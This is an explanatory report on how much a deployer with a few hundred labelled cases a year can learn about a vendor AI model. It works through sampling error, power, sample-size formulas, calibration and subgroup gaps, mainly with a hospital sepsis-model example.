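# Can Hospitals, Schools and Firms Detect Failures in Vendor AI Models from a Few Hundred Cases?

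## What a local check is and how chance limits it

Hospitals, schools and employers increasingly use AI models from other companies. The company that builds or supplies the model is the vendor, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. Local validation means testing the model on the deployer's own cases, before or during use, by comparing its output for each case with the true answer, or label. Deployers usually want the test to detect any degradation, meaning a real fall in performance since an earlier period or below a stated level, and any subgroup gap, meaning a real difference in performance between groups of people. Many deployers have only a few hundred labelled cases a year, which limits what they can learn however carefully they run the test.

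The Epic Sepsis Model shows why hospitals need to test vendor models. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released the tool in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. Hospitals had used the model routinely without noticing the shortfall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from them how a model performs across a population. Wong, Currey and colleagues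 (2026) tested the second version at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, and the researchers advised every institution to validate the model locally.

Vendors can add AI features to school products without notice. Apfel (2026), in *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works*, reported that one school principal described discovering AI in tools the school already used, and that in a review of ten curriculum and software vendors, one had outside evidence that its AI features improved learning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) likewise describes opaque and insufficiently tested tools that shape student outcomes. A school whose vendor's model marks 300 essays a year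 can at least have a teacher mark the same essays, though this takes the teacher's time.

Employers may not have that option. *District HR leaders* (Merod, 2026) reported that AI is spreading in school districts and that some of their human-resources leaders think it can make them more efficient. Suppose an employer uses a bought screening tool to rank 300 applicants a year and hires 20. It learns how those 20 perform in the job but never how the other 280 would have done, so it has 20 labelled cases.

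### One hospital, 400 patients

Consider a hospital that scores 400 patients a year with a vendor's model. The model is right for 90% of them. Thirty-two patients, or 8%, have the outcome that the model is meant to predict, and the model flags about 80% of these 32. That share is the model's sensitivity. Eighty of the 400 patients belong to a minority group, and about 6 of those 80 have the outcome. In whole patients, the year looks like this:

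| | Outcome | No outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 6 | 334 | 340 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The model is right for 360 patients (26 plus 334). A rule that flagged nobody would be right for 368, or 92%, but would be useless. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide when the outcome is uncommon. A hospital will also want to know the sensitivity, but it has only 32 patients from whom to estimate it.

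Many real outcomes are rarer still. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a vendor's model did worse in two children's emergency departments than the vendor had reported. In the period before the hospital switched on the alert, there were 741 cases of sepsis in 268,102 visits. At that rate, 400 visits would include about one case.

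### How far chance moves the score

If the hospital tested the same model on many sets of 400 similar patients, and the model's true accuracy stayed at 90%, the number of correct answers would still vary around 360. One set might give 353 and another 366, because some sets happen to contain more of the patients whom the model gets wrong. This variation is called sampling error.

Its size follows from a short calculation. Count each case as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and write p for the true accuracy. A single case then has mean p and variance p(1 − p), which for p = 0.9 is 0.09. Variances of independent cases add, so the number of correct answers among n cases has variance np(1 − p). For 400 cases that is 36, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 6 patients. Dividing by n turns the count into a proportion and gives the standard error:

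SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

With this many cases, the scores closely follow a bell-shaped curve, with 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. An unchanged model will therefore score between about 87% and 93% in 95 out of 100 sets of patients. The hospital sees only one set and does not know p, so it puts its measured accuracy into the formula instead and reports a 95% confidence interval, here 90% plus or minus 2.9 points. The 95% means that if many hospitals computed intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

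The simple formula gives intervals that are too narrow when cases are few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results with a known true accuracy. With 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and whenever a model got every case right, the interval had zero width. They recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, which shifts the centre slightly towards 50% and stays between 0 and 100%. For 360 correct out of 400, the Wilson interval is 86.7% to 92.6%, which is close to the simple formula's result.

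The hospital can estimate sensitivity only roughly. The model flagged 26 of the 32 patients with the outcome, which gives a Wilson interval of 65% to 91%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the model misses one patient in eleven or one in three. With 1,345 sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 60%, with an interval of 57% to 62%. The minority group in the running example has only about six patients with the outcome, so a single patient changes the measured sensitivity by about 17 percentage points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a statistics package for small AI evaluations that reports no results for fewer than 15 cases, a minimum based partly on simulations and partly on judgement.

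All these figures also assume that the cases are independent. If the 400 records come from 250 patients, the model will tend to repeat its errors across the same patient's records, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### False alarms, power and the smallest fall a check can find

Because an unchanged model can score 88%, the hospital needs a rule for when a low score counts as a warning. Suppose the vendor states an accuracy of 90%, and the hospital raises an alarm if the model is right for fewer than 350 of the 400 patients (87.5%).

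Because of chance, a model's measured accuracy varies around its true accuracy. If a model still performs as stated, its scores center on 90%, and if its true accuracy has fallen to 86%, they center on 86%. The two ranges of scores overlap, so a hospital that raises an alarm below 87.5% will sometimes be wrong. A model that still performs as stated has about a 5% chance of scoring below that line. This is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the check reports a problem when there is none. A model that has fallen to 86% has about an 80% chance of scoring below the line. This is the check's power, the chance that it detects a drop of that size. In the other 20% of cases where accuracy has fallen to 86%, the hospital sees an acceptable score.

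The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true change that a check would find with a stated power, by convention 80%. In the picture, it is the distance between the two peaks, four points. Smaller falls may still trigger the alarm, but less reliably. If the true accuracy drops by two points, to 88%, the hospital has little more than a one-in-three chance of noticing that year. This calculation treats the 90% benchmark as exact. If the benchmark is last year's score, chance has affected it too, and the minimum detectable difference is larger.

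Moving the alarm line reduces one error but increases the other. If the hospital lowers it to about 86.5%, the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, but the power to detect a drop to 86% falls from 80% to about 60%. Reducing both errors requires narrower curves, and therefore more cases. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes 1,600 patients instead of 400.

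The 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power are conventions. They allow a 20% chance of missing the problem but only a 5% chance of a false alarm, which treats a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. For a sepsis model, a miss may be the worse error, since it can lead to deaths while a false alarm leads to an audit. A hospital that accepted false alarms in 10% of years would raise its power to detect the same four-point fall to nearly 90%. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that deployers should openly choose a balance that suits their setting and state the resulting error rates.

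A rule of thumb with no stated error rate can produce many false alarms in small samples. Many companies watch for changes in a model's inputs with the Population Stability Index, which compares how often each category of an input occurs in two periods, and treat any value above 0.10 as at least a moderate change. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that the error rates of this cut-off depend on the number of cases and categories. By Ba's formula, the index for an input with ten categories and no real change will exceed 0.10 about 2% of the time with 400 patients in each period, and about 90% of the time with 80 in each.

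### Detectable differences and differences that matter

A test result depends on both the number of cases and the size of the change. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) warns that a very small difference can be statistically significant in a large sample, and advises researchers to decide beforehand how large a difference would be clinically important and how many cases they need to detect it. A vendor with 100,000 labelled cases could reliably detect a fall of a quarter of a point, which few clinicians would care about.

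The deployer has the opposite problem, which is that a check can miss a real failure. Suppose the sensitivity of the hospital's model falls from 80% to 60%, so that it misses six more of the 32 patients each year. Clinicians would call that serious. Yet six patients are only 1.5% of 400, so overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. The alarm at 87.5% would go off about a quarter of the time, so a year without an alarm is weak evidence that the model still works.

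Dolin and colleagues build the distinction into the test. The deployer sets the largest fall in accuracy it would tolerate, and the test raises an alarm only when the data show a larger fall. This keeps the hospital from acting on trivial falls but reduces the test's power. If the hospital tolerates a fall of two points, true accuracy has to drop to about 84% before the check has an 80% chance of showing that the limit has been passed.

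### Three causes of a worse result

When a model really has got worse, the vendor may have changed it, or the population or the relationship between inputs and outcomes may have changed.

Epic kept the name of its sepsis model for the second version but replaced the regression formula with a large set of decision trees and let each site adjust the model to local records. Wong and colleagues found that the new version outperformed the old one at all four health systems. Even so, a hospital could infer little about the new version from what it had learned about the old one. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new model, while more than 100 still ran the original.

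A change in the patient population can lower an unchanged model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right for 92% of younger patients and 84% of older ones. Its overall accuracy is 90% if a quarter of the patients are older, but 88% if half are. Statisticians call this kind of change in the mix of inputs covariate shift. They call it label shift when the outcome becomes more or less common.

The third cause is concept drift, in which the same inputs no longer predict the same outcomes. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give the example of a hospital that adopts a new version of the standard diagnostic codes, so a model trained on the old definitions misinterprets the new ones. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, gives new treatment guidelines and a change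 of laboratory hardware as other everyday events that can make predictions fail.

In real episodes, these causes can occur together. As COVID-19 reached 24 US hospitals, the share of patients who set off sepsis alerts rose from 9% to 21% within weeks, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. More alerts do not necessarily mean more errors, but the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues attribute those alerts to both a change in the mix of patients and a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

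It is less clear how often models degrade when the vendor has not changed them. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation that did not change the models or their thresholds. Calibration (the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies) drifted in all four after deployment. The drift was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or late data, than with changes in the patients. Four systems in one organisation are too few to estimate a general rate. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a broader study that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions against treating that figure as a forecast for pathology tools.

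The right remedy for a failure depends on its cause. A hospital can ask the vendor to restore an earlier version of the model, but that will not help if the hospital's own laboratory has changed how it records a test. The hospital cannot tell from a yearly accuracy figure whether a vendor update or a laboratory change caused the failure. A dated log of vendor updates, new equipment and changes in coding practice can at least narrow the possible causes, and a hospital can keep one however few patients it has.

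## How many cases it takes to detect a drop in performance

If a model's stated accuracy is 90%, a hospital with 400 cases a year has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about four percentage points. A deployer planning a check often knows how large a fall would matter and needs to work out how many labelled cases it must collect to detect one of that size.

### Against a fixed target

Suppose the hospital would act if accuracy fell from 90% to 85%. Write p₀ for the target (0.90), p₁ for the fallen accuracy (0.85) and n for the number of cases. The alarm line has to meet two conditions. First, an unchanged model should score below it only 5% of the time. Since 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors below the centre, this fixes the line at

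line = p₀ − 1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Second, a model that has fallen to p₁ should score below the line 80% of the time, so the line must lie 0.84 standard errors above p₁:

line = p₁ + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n).

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

For a fall from 90% to 85%, the expression in square brackets is (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.357)/0.05, or about 15.9. Squaring it gives about 250 cases, which the hospital would collect in seven or eight months.

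Halving the size of the drop roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. Detecting a 10-point drop takes about 70 cases, a 2.5-point drop about 950, and a one-point drop about 5,700, which is 14 years of the hospital's patients.

This is a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall in performance. To test for improvement as well, the hospital would have to split the 5% false-alarm rate between the two directions. The 1.645 would become 1.96, and the number of cases would rise from about 250 to about 315.

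### Comparing two periods

Often the hospital has no fixed target and compares this year's accuracy with last year's. Chance now affects both scores. Variances add for a difference as they do for a sum, so with n cases in each period the standard error of the difference is

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are now the true accuracies in the first and second periods. For a two-sided test with 80% power, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

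n = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a fall from 90% to 85%, this is 7.84 × 0.2175/0.0025, or about 680 cases in each period. The hospital needs nearly 1,400 labelled cases in all, compared with 250 for the fixed target. Most of the increase comes from the second source of chance variation. Even a one-sided comparison would need about 540 cases in each period.

At 400 patients a year, the hospital would need almost three and a half years to collect two periods of 680 cases. If it compares one year of 400 with the next, the smallest fall it can detect with 80% power is about 6.7 points, from 90% to 83.3%. The model's errors would have to rise from 40 a year to about 67. The hospital would miss a five-point fall more than 40% of the time.

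These calculations assume that the two periods contain different patients. Running two versions of a model on the same cases can be much more precise, but it shows only what changed in the model.

### The vendor's figure as a target

The accuracy that a vendor publishes is an estimate from a sample. If the vendor measured 90% accuracy on 1,000 cases, the standard error is about one point. A deployer may want to treat the published figure as a fixed target because that requires far fewer cases, but the one-sample formula leaves out this error.

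Published figures also tend to be too high, because some of what a model learns is peculiar to the data it was developed on. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, cite a review in which the average AUROC was 0.787 as reported by developers and 0.757 on outside data. They suggest allowing for a drop of 0.05 when planning a test. They also warn of larger drops where patients are more alike than those in the development data. For instance, a model that ranks patients partly by age will do worse in a clinic where everyone is over 75, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

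So if the hospital measures 84% against a published 90%, it has good evidence that the vendor's figure does not hold locally, which may be enough to reopen the contract. The gap is not evidence that the model has got worse, because its accuracy at this hospital may have been 84% from the first day.

To detect degradation, the hospital needs its own baseline, which will be more precise if it covers several years. With a three-year baseline of 1,200 patients, the smallest fall the hospital can detect in a new year of 400 patients is about 5.5 points, compared with 6.7 with a one-year baseline of 400. This works only if the vendor did not change the model during those three years. Alternatively, the hospital's clinicians can set the minimum accuracy they need, regardless of what the vendor reports. This minimum has no sampling error, so the one-sample formula applies unchanged.

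### Measures that rest on fewer patients

All 400 patients contribute to the accuracy figure, but other measures use only some of them. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, set out the standard error and the required sample size for each of the common ones. Most are simple proportions, so the familiar formula applies, with the relevant group of patients in place of the total. For the running example it gives:

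| Measure | Patients it rests on | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 400 | 90% | ± 3 points |
| Specificity: share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged | 368 | 91% | ± 3 points |
| Positive predictive value: share of flagged patients who have the outcome | 60 | 43% | ± 13 points |
| Sensitivity | 32 | about 80% | ± 14 points |

Clinicians are likely to ask first how many sick patients the model misses and how many of its alerts are right, but these are the least certain measures.

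Whittle and colleagues suggest aiming for a 95% interval no more than 10 percentage points wide (plus or minus five). By their formulas, the hospital would need about 140 patients to estimate its accuracy that precisely. To estimate sensitivity equally precisely, it would need about 245 patients with the outcome. Finding that many would take nearly 3,100 patients, or almost eight years of cases.

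Detecting a change in sensitivity is just as slow. Suppose clinicians would want to know if sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, so that the model missed three in ten people with the outcome instead of two. With p₀ = 0.80 and p₁ = 0.70, the one-sample formula gives n = 109, where n counts only people with the outcome. The hospital needs more than three years to see that many. Comparing two periods takes about 290 people with the outcome in each, or nine years of data on either side of the change. If the hospital compares one year's 32 people with the outcome with the next year's 32, sensitivity has to fall from 80% to below 50% before the hospital will probably detect the drop.

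A fall in performance must be larger than the margin in the table for a check to have about an 80% chance of detecting it. If the hospital's margin is plus or minus 14 points, a two-sided test against a fixed target has only about an even chance of detecting a true 14-point fall. The test detects a fall only when the sample shows one of at least 1.96 standard errors, which is the same as the margin, and about half of all samples will show a fall smaller than the true one.

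### Ranking and calibration

Many models produce a risk score, and a deployer may want to test the scores directly. The AUROC is the usual measure of how well they rank patients. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, explain that the calculation compares every patient who had the outcome with every patient who did not. The running example has 32 × 368 = 11,776 such pairs, but the same 32 patients appear in all of them. If three of the 32 happen to be unusual cases with low scores, they affect 3 × 368 = 1,104 pairs and lower the AUROC.

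A formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982 allows for this overlap. Write A for the AUROC, n₁ for the number of patients with the outcome and n₀ for the number without. Then

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ is the chance that two random patients with the outcome both score higher than one patient without it. Q₂ is the chance that one patient with the outcome scores higher than two patients without it.

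The model in the running example would have an AUROC above 0.85, but many clinical models rank patients less well. For one with an AUROC of 0.75, tested on the same numbers of patients, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. The variance is 0.0026, the standard error 0.051 and the 95% interval 0.75 plus or minus 0.10. Almost all the uncertainty comes from having only 32 patients with the outcome. Even with unlimited data on patients without it, the margin would still be about 0.10. For the hospital's actual sample, the slightly different formula in Grolleau and colleagues' free web tool gives a margin of 0.09. They recommend an interval no wider than 0.1 in total, for which this hospital would need about 1,230 patients, 99 with the outcome.

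Epic's first sepsis model is one of the best-known failures of a vendor's model, but a small hospital might have missed the problem in a year of its own data. If the hospital had 400 patients, 32 of them with sepsis, and measured an AUROC of 0.65, as the outside studies did, its confidence interval would be about 0.54 to 0.76, which just reaches the bottom of the range that Epic reported. If it had tested the model against a fixed target of 0.76, it would have had about a 70% chance of detecting the shortfall.

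A model can rank patients well and still give risks that are all too high or too low. The simplest check of calibration divides the number of outcomes observed by the number the model predicted, ideally giving a ratio of 1. If the hospital's model predicted 32 outcomes and 32 occurred, the ratio is 1, but the number of outcomes varies by chance. Riley and colleagues give the standard error of the ratio's logarithm as √((1 − φ)/O), where φ is the share of patients with the outcome and O is the number of outcomes observed. With φ at 8%, the standard error is √(0.92/32), or 0.17. Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval of 0.72 to 1.39 for the ratio. The true rate of outcomes could therefore be anywhere from 28% below the model's prediction to 39% above it.

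The overall ratio can also be 1 when errors cancel out, such as when predicted risks are too high for the sickest patients and too low for the rest. Statisticians check for this with the calibration slope, which relates predicted risks to observed outcomes across the whole range. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the model's high risks are too high and its low risks too low. For the model with an AUROC of 0.75, a hospital could use a year's data to estimate the slope only to between about 0.6 and 1.4. It therefore could not distinguish an ideal slope from a slope of 0.6, which would mean that the predictions were badly exaggerated.

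### From the 100-event rule to tailored calculations

Medical statisticians have studied these problems as questions of external validation, which means testing a prediction model on data that its developers did not use. For years they recommended sample sizes based on rules of thumb. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, trace one of these rules to a 2005 study. It recommended at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without, to give 80% power to detect a difference of, for example, 0.1 in AUROC from a set value.

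Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, reached a similar number by experiment. They tested six published models that predict heart disease or diabetes on the records of more than two million patients of British general practices. The data set was so large that they could treat each model's performance on all of it as the true value. They drew 10,000 random samples at each of twelve sizes, from five outcomes up to 1,000, and compared each model's performance on the samples with its true value. They concluded that a validation needs at least 100 outcomes and ideally 200 or more.

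A review cited by Collins and colleagues found that just under half of external validations used fewer than 100 outcomes. One study tested a model that predicts death after chest surgery on 155 patients, eight of whom died, and reported an AUROC-type score of 0.95, with an interval of 0.91 to 0.99. Another study had a single outcome and reported a score of 1.00, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.00. A deployer with few outcomes can easily produce the same kind of result, because standard software prints an interval however few cases it is given.

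The hospital in the running example would need more than three years to reach 100 outcomes and more than six to reach 200, and even 200 might be too few. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated validations of a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. With about 100 outcomes, the interval for the AUROC was fairly narrow, at 0.09, but the interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide. With 200 outcomes, the slope's interval was still 0.33 wide, and narrowing it to 0.2 took 531 outcomes among 2,430 patients. They also found that the number of outcomes needed depends on the model. When a model gives most patients similar risks, its slope is much harder to estimate, and even 500 outcomes can leave it very uncertain.

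Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a model that predicts which patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. They generated the outcomes from the model's own predictions, so the model was perfectly calibrated and each study's calibration curve should have followed the diagonal. Instead, the curves spread widely around it. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across studies. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. A hospital whose study produced one of the more extreme curves could easily have rejected a well-calibrated model.

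Riley and colleagues propose replacing the round numbers with four sample-size calculations for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. The researcher chooses how precisely to estimate each of four measures, calculates the sample size each one requires and uses the largest. The measures include the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, the calibration slope and the AUROC.

The fourth is net benefit, which measures whether acting on the model does more good than harm. It is the number of sick patients the model catches minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by how much it matters. Suppose staff would accept nine false alarms to catch one more case. Each false alarm then counts as one-ninth of a catch, so the hospital's 34 false alarms offset about four of its 26 catches, and the net benefit is about 22 catches.

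For the covid-19 model, where 43% of patients deteriorated, the largest of the four sample sizes was 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated. Estimating the calibration slope required that many, while estimating the AUROC required only 347. Rarer outcomes need larger samples. Riley and colleagues (2021) calculated the sample size for a model that predicts mechanical heart valve failure, which happened to 1.8% of patients. It needed 9,835 patients, of whom only about 177 would have a valve failure.

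The method gives a sample size of about 3,000 patients for the 400-patient hospital and the model with an AUROC of 0.75, using the same target for the slope as in the covid-19 example. The hospital would need seven or eight years to collect that much data, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then.

These numbers depend on choices that a deployer could make differently. Riley and colleagues call their target widths subjective, and they designed the method for research studies that aim to give strong evidence about a model. A hospital may only want to know whether using the model is better than using none. With the formula they use for net benefit, the running example's year of data gives an interval of roughly 18 to 27 net catches out of a possible 32. The interval is far above zero, so 400 patients are enough to show that the model is better than none, provided the hospital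 has weighed false alarms correctly, though they are too few to show whether its predicted risks are accurate.

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, also object that the four calculations assume a level of performance for the model, which is what the study sets out to measure. The calculations also achieve the chosen precision only on average, so an individual study may be less precise. Sadatsafavi and colleagues replace the single assumed level with a range of plausible ones, and find that sample sizes based on the value of the resulting decision can be considerably smaller.

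### Errors that have not yet happened

Some failures are so serious that a deployer wants to know whether they happen at all. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, and clinicians check 400 drafts for dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose. Even if they find none, the true error rate may be above zero.

If the true rate is p, each draft has a chance of 1 − p of being free of such errors, and the chance that all n drafts are free of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record is the one at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

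(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 400 clean drafts, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 3/400, or 0.75%. If the tool writes 20,000 summaries a year, a 0.75% error rate would mean 150 dangerous errors a year.

The hospital would have to check 3,000 drafts and find no errors to show that the error rate is below one in 1,000. If the rate is one in 1,000, a sample of 400 drafts has only a one-in-three chance of containing any errors.

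As with sensitivity, the n in the rule of three is the number of cases in which the failure could have occurred. If a model flagged all 32 patients who had the outcome, the hospital might report that the model missed nobody. The rule gives 3/32, so the model could still miss up to about 9% of such patients in the long run.

### Small tests of generative tools

Routine use of a generative tool doesn't produce outcomes to check its answers against, so deployers usually test it on a set of questions or tasks and have someone judge the answers. Writing good test items and judging the answers takes experts' time, and specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds of items. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of a legal test of 510 contracts, which law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of about two million dollars. The contracts cover 25 types, so dividing the test by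 type makes the samples even smaller.

Suppose a hospital tests a tool that answers staff questions about hospital protocols, and 48 of 50 answers are right. The standard formula gives a confidence interval of 96% plus or minus 5.4 points, which runs past 100%. The formula assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but a score near 100% can fall much further than it can rise. It also computes the standard error from the measured score, so a lucky run of correct answers narrows the interval while pushing the score further above the tool's true accuracy.

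Bowyer and colleagues compared the alternatives on simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the test's own results, also produced intervals that were too narrow. An exact method based on binomial probabilities was safe but gave wider intervals than necessary. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both did well. The Bayesian method starts by treating every true accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates this with the test results. With S right answers out of N, the updated distribution is a standard one called Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 48 right answers out of 50, both the Wilson and Bayesian intervals run from 87% to 99%.

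The Bayesian method is also useful when a vendor releases a new version. Suppose the old version answered 46 of 50 questions correctly and the new one answers 42 of 50 different questions correctly. A conventional test would find no significant difference, but the Bayesian calculation gives a probability of about 88% that the new version is worse. That may be enough for the hospital to delay the update while it tests the new version on more questions. The probability depends partly on the starting assumption. Bowyer and colleagues use a neutral one throughout, because a more confident assumption narrows the interval but can bias it if the assumption is wrong.

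They don't give a number of questions above which the standard formula becomes safe, because that number varies with the test. In their simulations, the better methods did no worse than the formula on larger tests, and for a simple score they are just as easy to compute. A deployer can therefore use them for tests of any size.

Intervals of this kind do not account for similarity between test items. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on a set of school mathematics problems made from templates, in which the same problem appears many times with different names and numbers. A small language model's score on 100 problems varied between tests with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, the usual 95% intervals were no wider and contained the true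 score only about half the time.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If a test has m items from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For the mathematics problems, ρ was 0.74 because a model that can solve one version of a problem can usually solve the others. With ten problems per template, the factor is 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

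Even a weak correlation matters when there are many items from each source. In a test of software tasks, Qiu found a typical correlation of less than 0.04 between tasks from the same code repository. Suppose a school checks a vendor's essay marker on 300 essays, 100 on each of three set questions. If ρ is 0.04, the factor is about 5, and the 300 essays give about as much information as 60 unrelated ones. For a marker that agrees with the teacher 90% of the time, the smallest detectable drop grows from about 5 points to about 11. This matters if the school wants to know how the marker will do on next year's questions. It could learn more by marking 30 essays on each of ten questions instead.

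### Detectable drops for four sample sizes

The table uses the formulas to calculate the minimum detectable difference for a model with 90% accuracy and 80% sensitivity, in a population where 8% of people have the outcome. The AUROC column is for a model that starts at 0.75. The comparisons with a fixed target are one-sided, and the comparison of two periods is two-sided, with the stated number of cases in each period. All cases are independent. The sensitivity and AUROC figures in the first row are approximate because there are only eight outcomes.

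| Cases | Cases with the outcome | Accuracy, against a fixed 90% | Accuracy, between two periods | Sensitivity, against a fixed 80% | AUROC, against a fixed 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8 points | 15 points | about 40 points | about 0.26 |
| 400 | 32 | 4 points | 6.7 points | 19 points | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 2.4 points | 4.1 points | 12 points | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 400 | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | 5 points | 0.04 |

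## Why gaps between groups are harder to detect

A model that is right for 90% of a hospital's patients may still work badly for some groups. To find out, the hospital has to split its 400 patients into groups and compare the results, so each result is based on fewer patients. In the running example, 320 patients belong to the majority group and 80 to the minority group, which has about six of the year's 32 patients with the outcome.

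### The smaller group limits the comparison

The two groups contain different patients, so their variances add, as they do for two periods. Write p₁ for the model's accuracy in the majority group and n₁ for the number of patients in it, and p₂ and n₂ for the same quantities in the minority group. The standard error of the gap is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

If the model is right for 90% of both groups, the first term is 0.09/320, or about 0.0003, and the second is 0.09/80, or about 0.0011. The minority group has a fifth of the patients but contributes four-fifths of the variance. The standard error of the gap is 3.75 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for overall accuracy.

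For a two-sided test to have 80% power, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors. The standard error grows as the minority group's accuracy falls, because p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, is larger at 76% than at 90%. The gap would therefore have to be about 14 points, with the model right for 90% of the majority and only 76% of the minority. If the true gap were five points, the hospital would detect it in about one year out of five.

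Adding more majority patients would hardly help. Ten times as many would lower the smallest detectable gap only from 14.2 points to 13.4, while doubling the minority group to 160 patients would lower it to 10. To detect a five-point gap with 80% power, the hospital would need about 470 minority patients, nearly six years' worth.

The hospital could instead check whether the model meets a set standard in the minority group. With 80 patients, a one-sided test against a fixed 90% standard can detect a shortfall of about nine points. This does not measure the gap between the groups, however, because a model can meet the standard in both and still be much better in one.

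A model is also likely to be least reliable for small groups, because the vendor had fewer of their cases too. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, calculated how precisely a kidney injury model developed with data from 795 patients would estimate individual patients' risks. The 95% interval around a patient's predicted risk would be 0.13 wide on average for White patients and 0.35 for Asian patients.

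### Gaps in missed cases

For a model that warns of a dangerous condition, the most serious gap is in sensitivity. Of the hospital's patients with the outcome, 26 are in the majority group and six are in the minority group. The bell curve is a poor approximation for six people, so statisticians use Fisher's exact test, which counts the possibilities directly.

Suppose the model misses 5 of the 26 majority patients (19%) and 3 of the 6 minority patients (50%), for a total of eight missed patients among 32. If group membership made no difference, any six of the 32 patients would be equally likely to form the minority group. Of the 906,192 ways to choose six patients from 32, 134,036 include at least three of the eight missed patients. The chance of a result at least this lopsided, called the p-value, is therefore 134,036/906,192, or about 0.15. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate requires a p-value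 of 0.05 or less, so the hospital could not report a gap.

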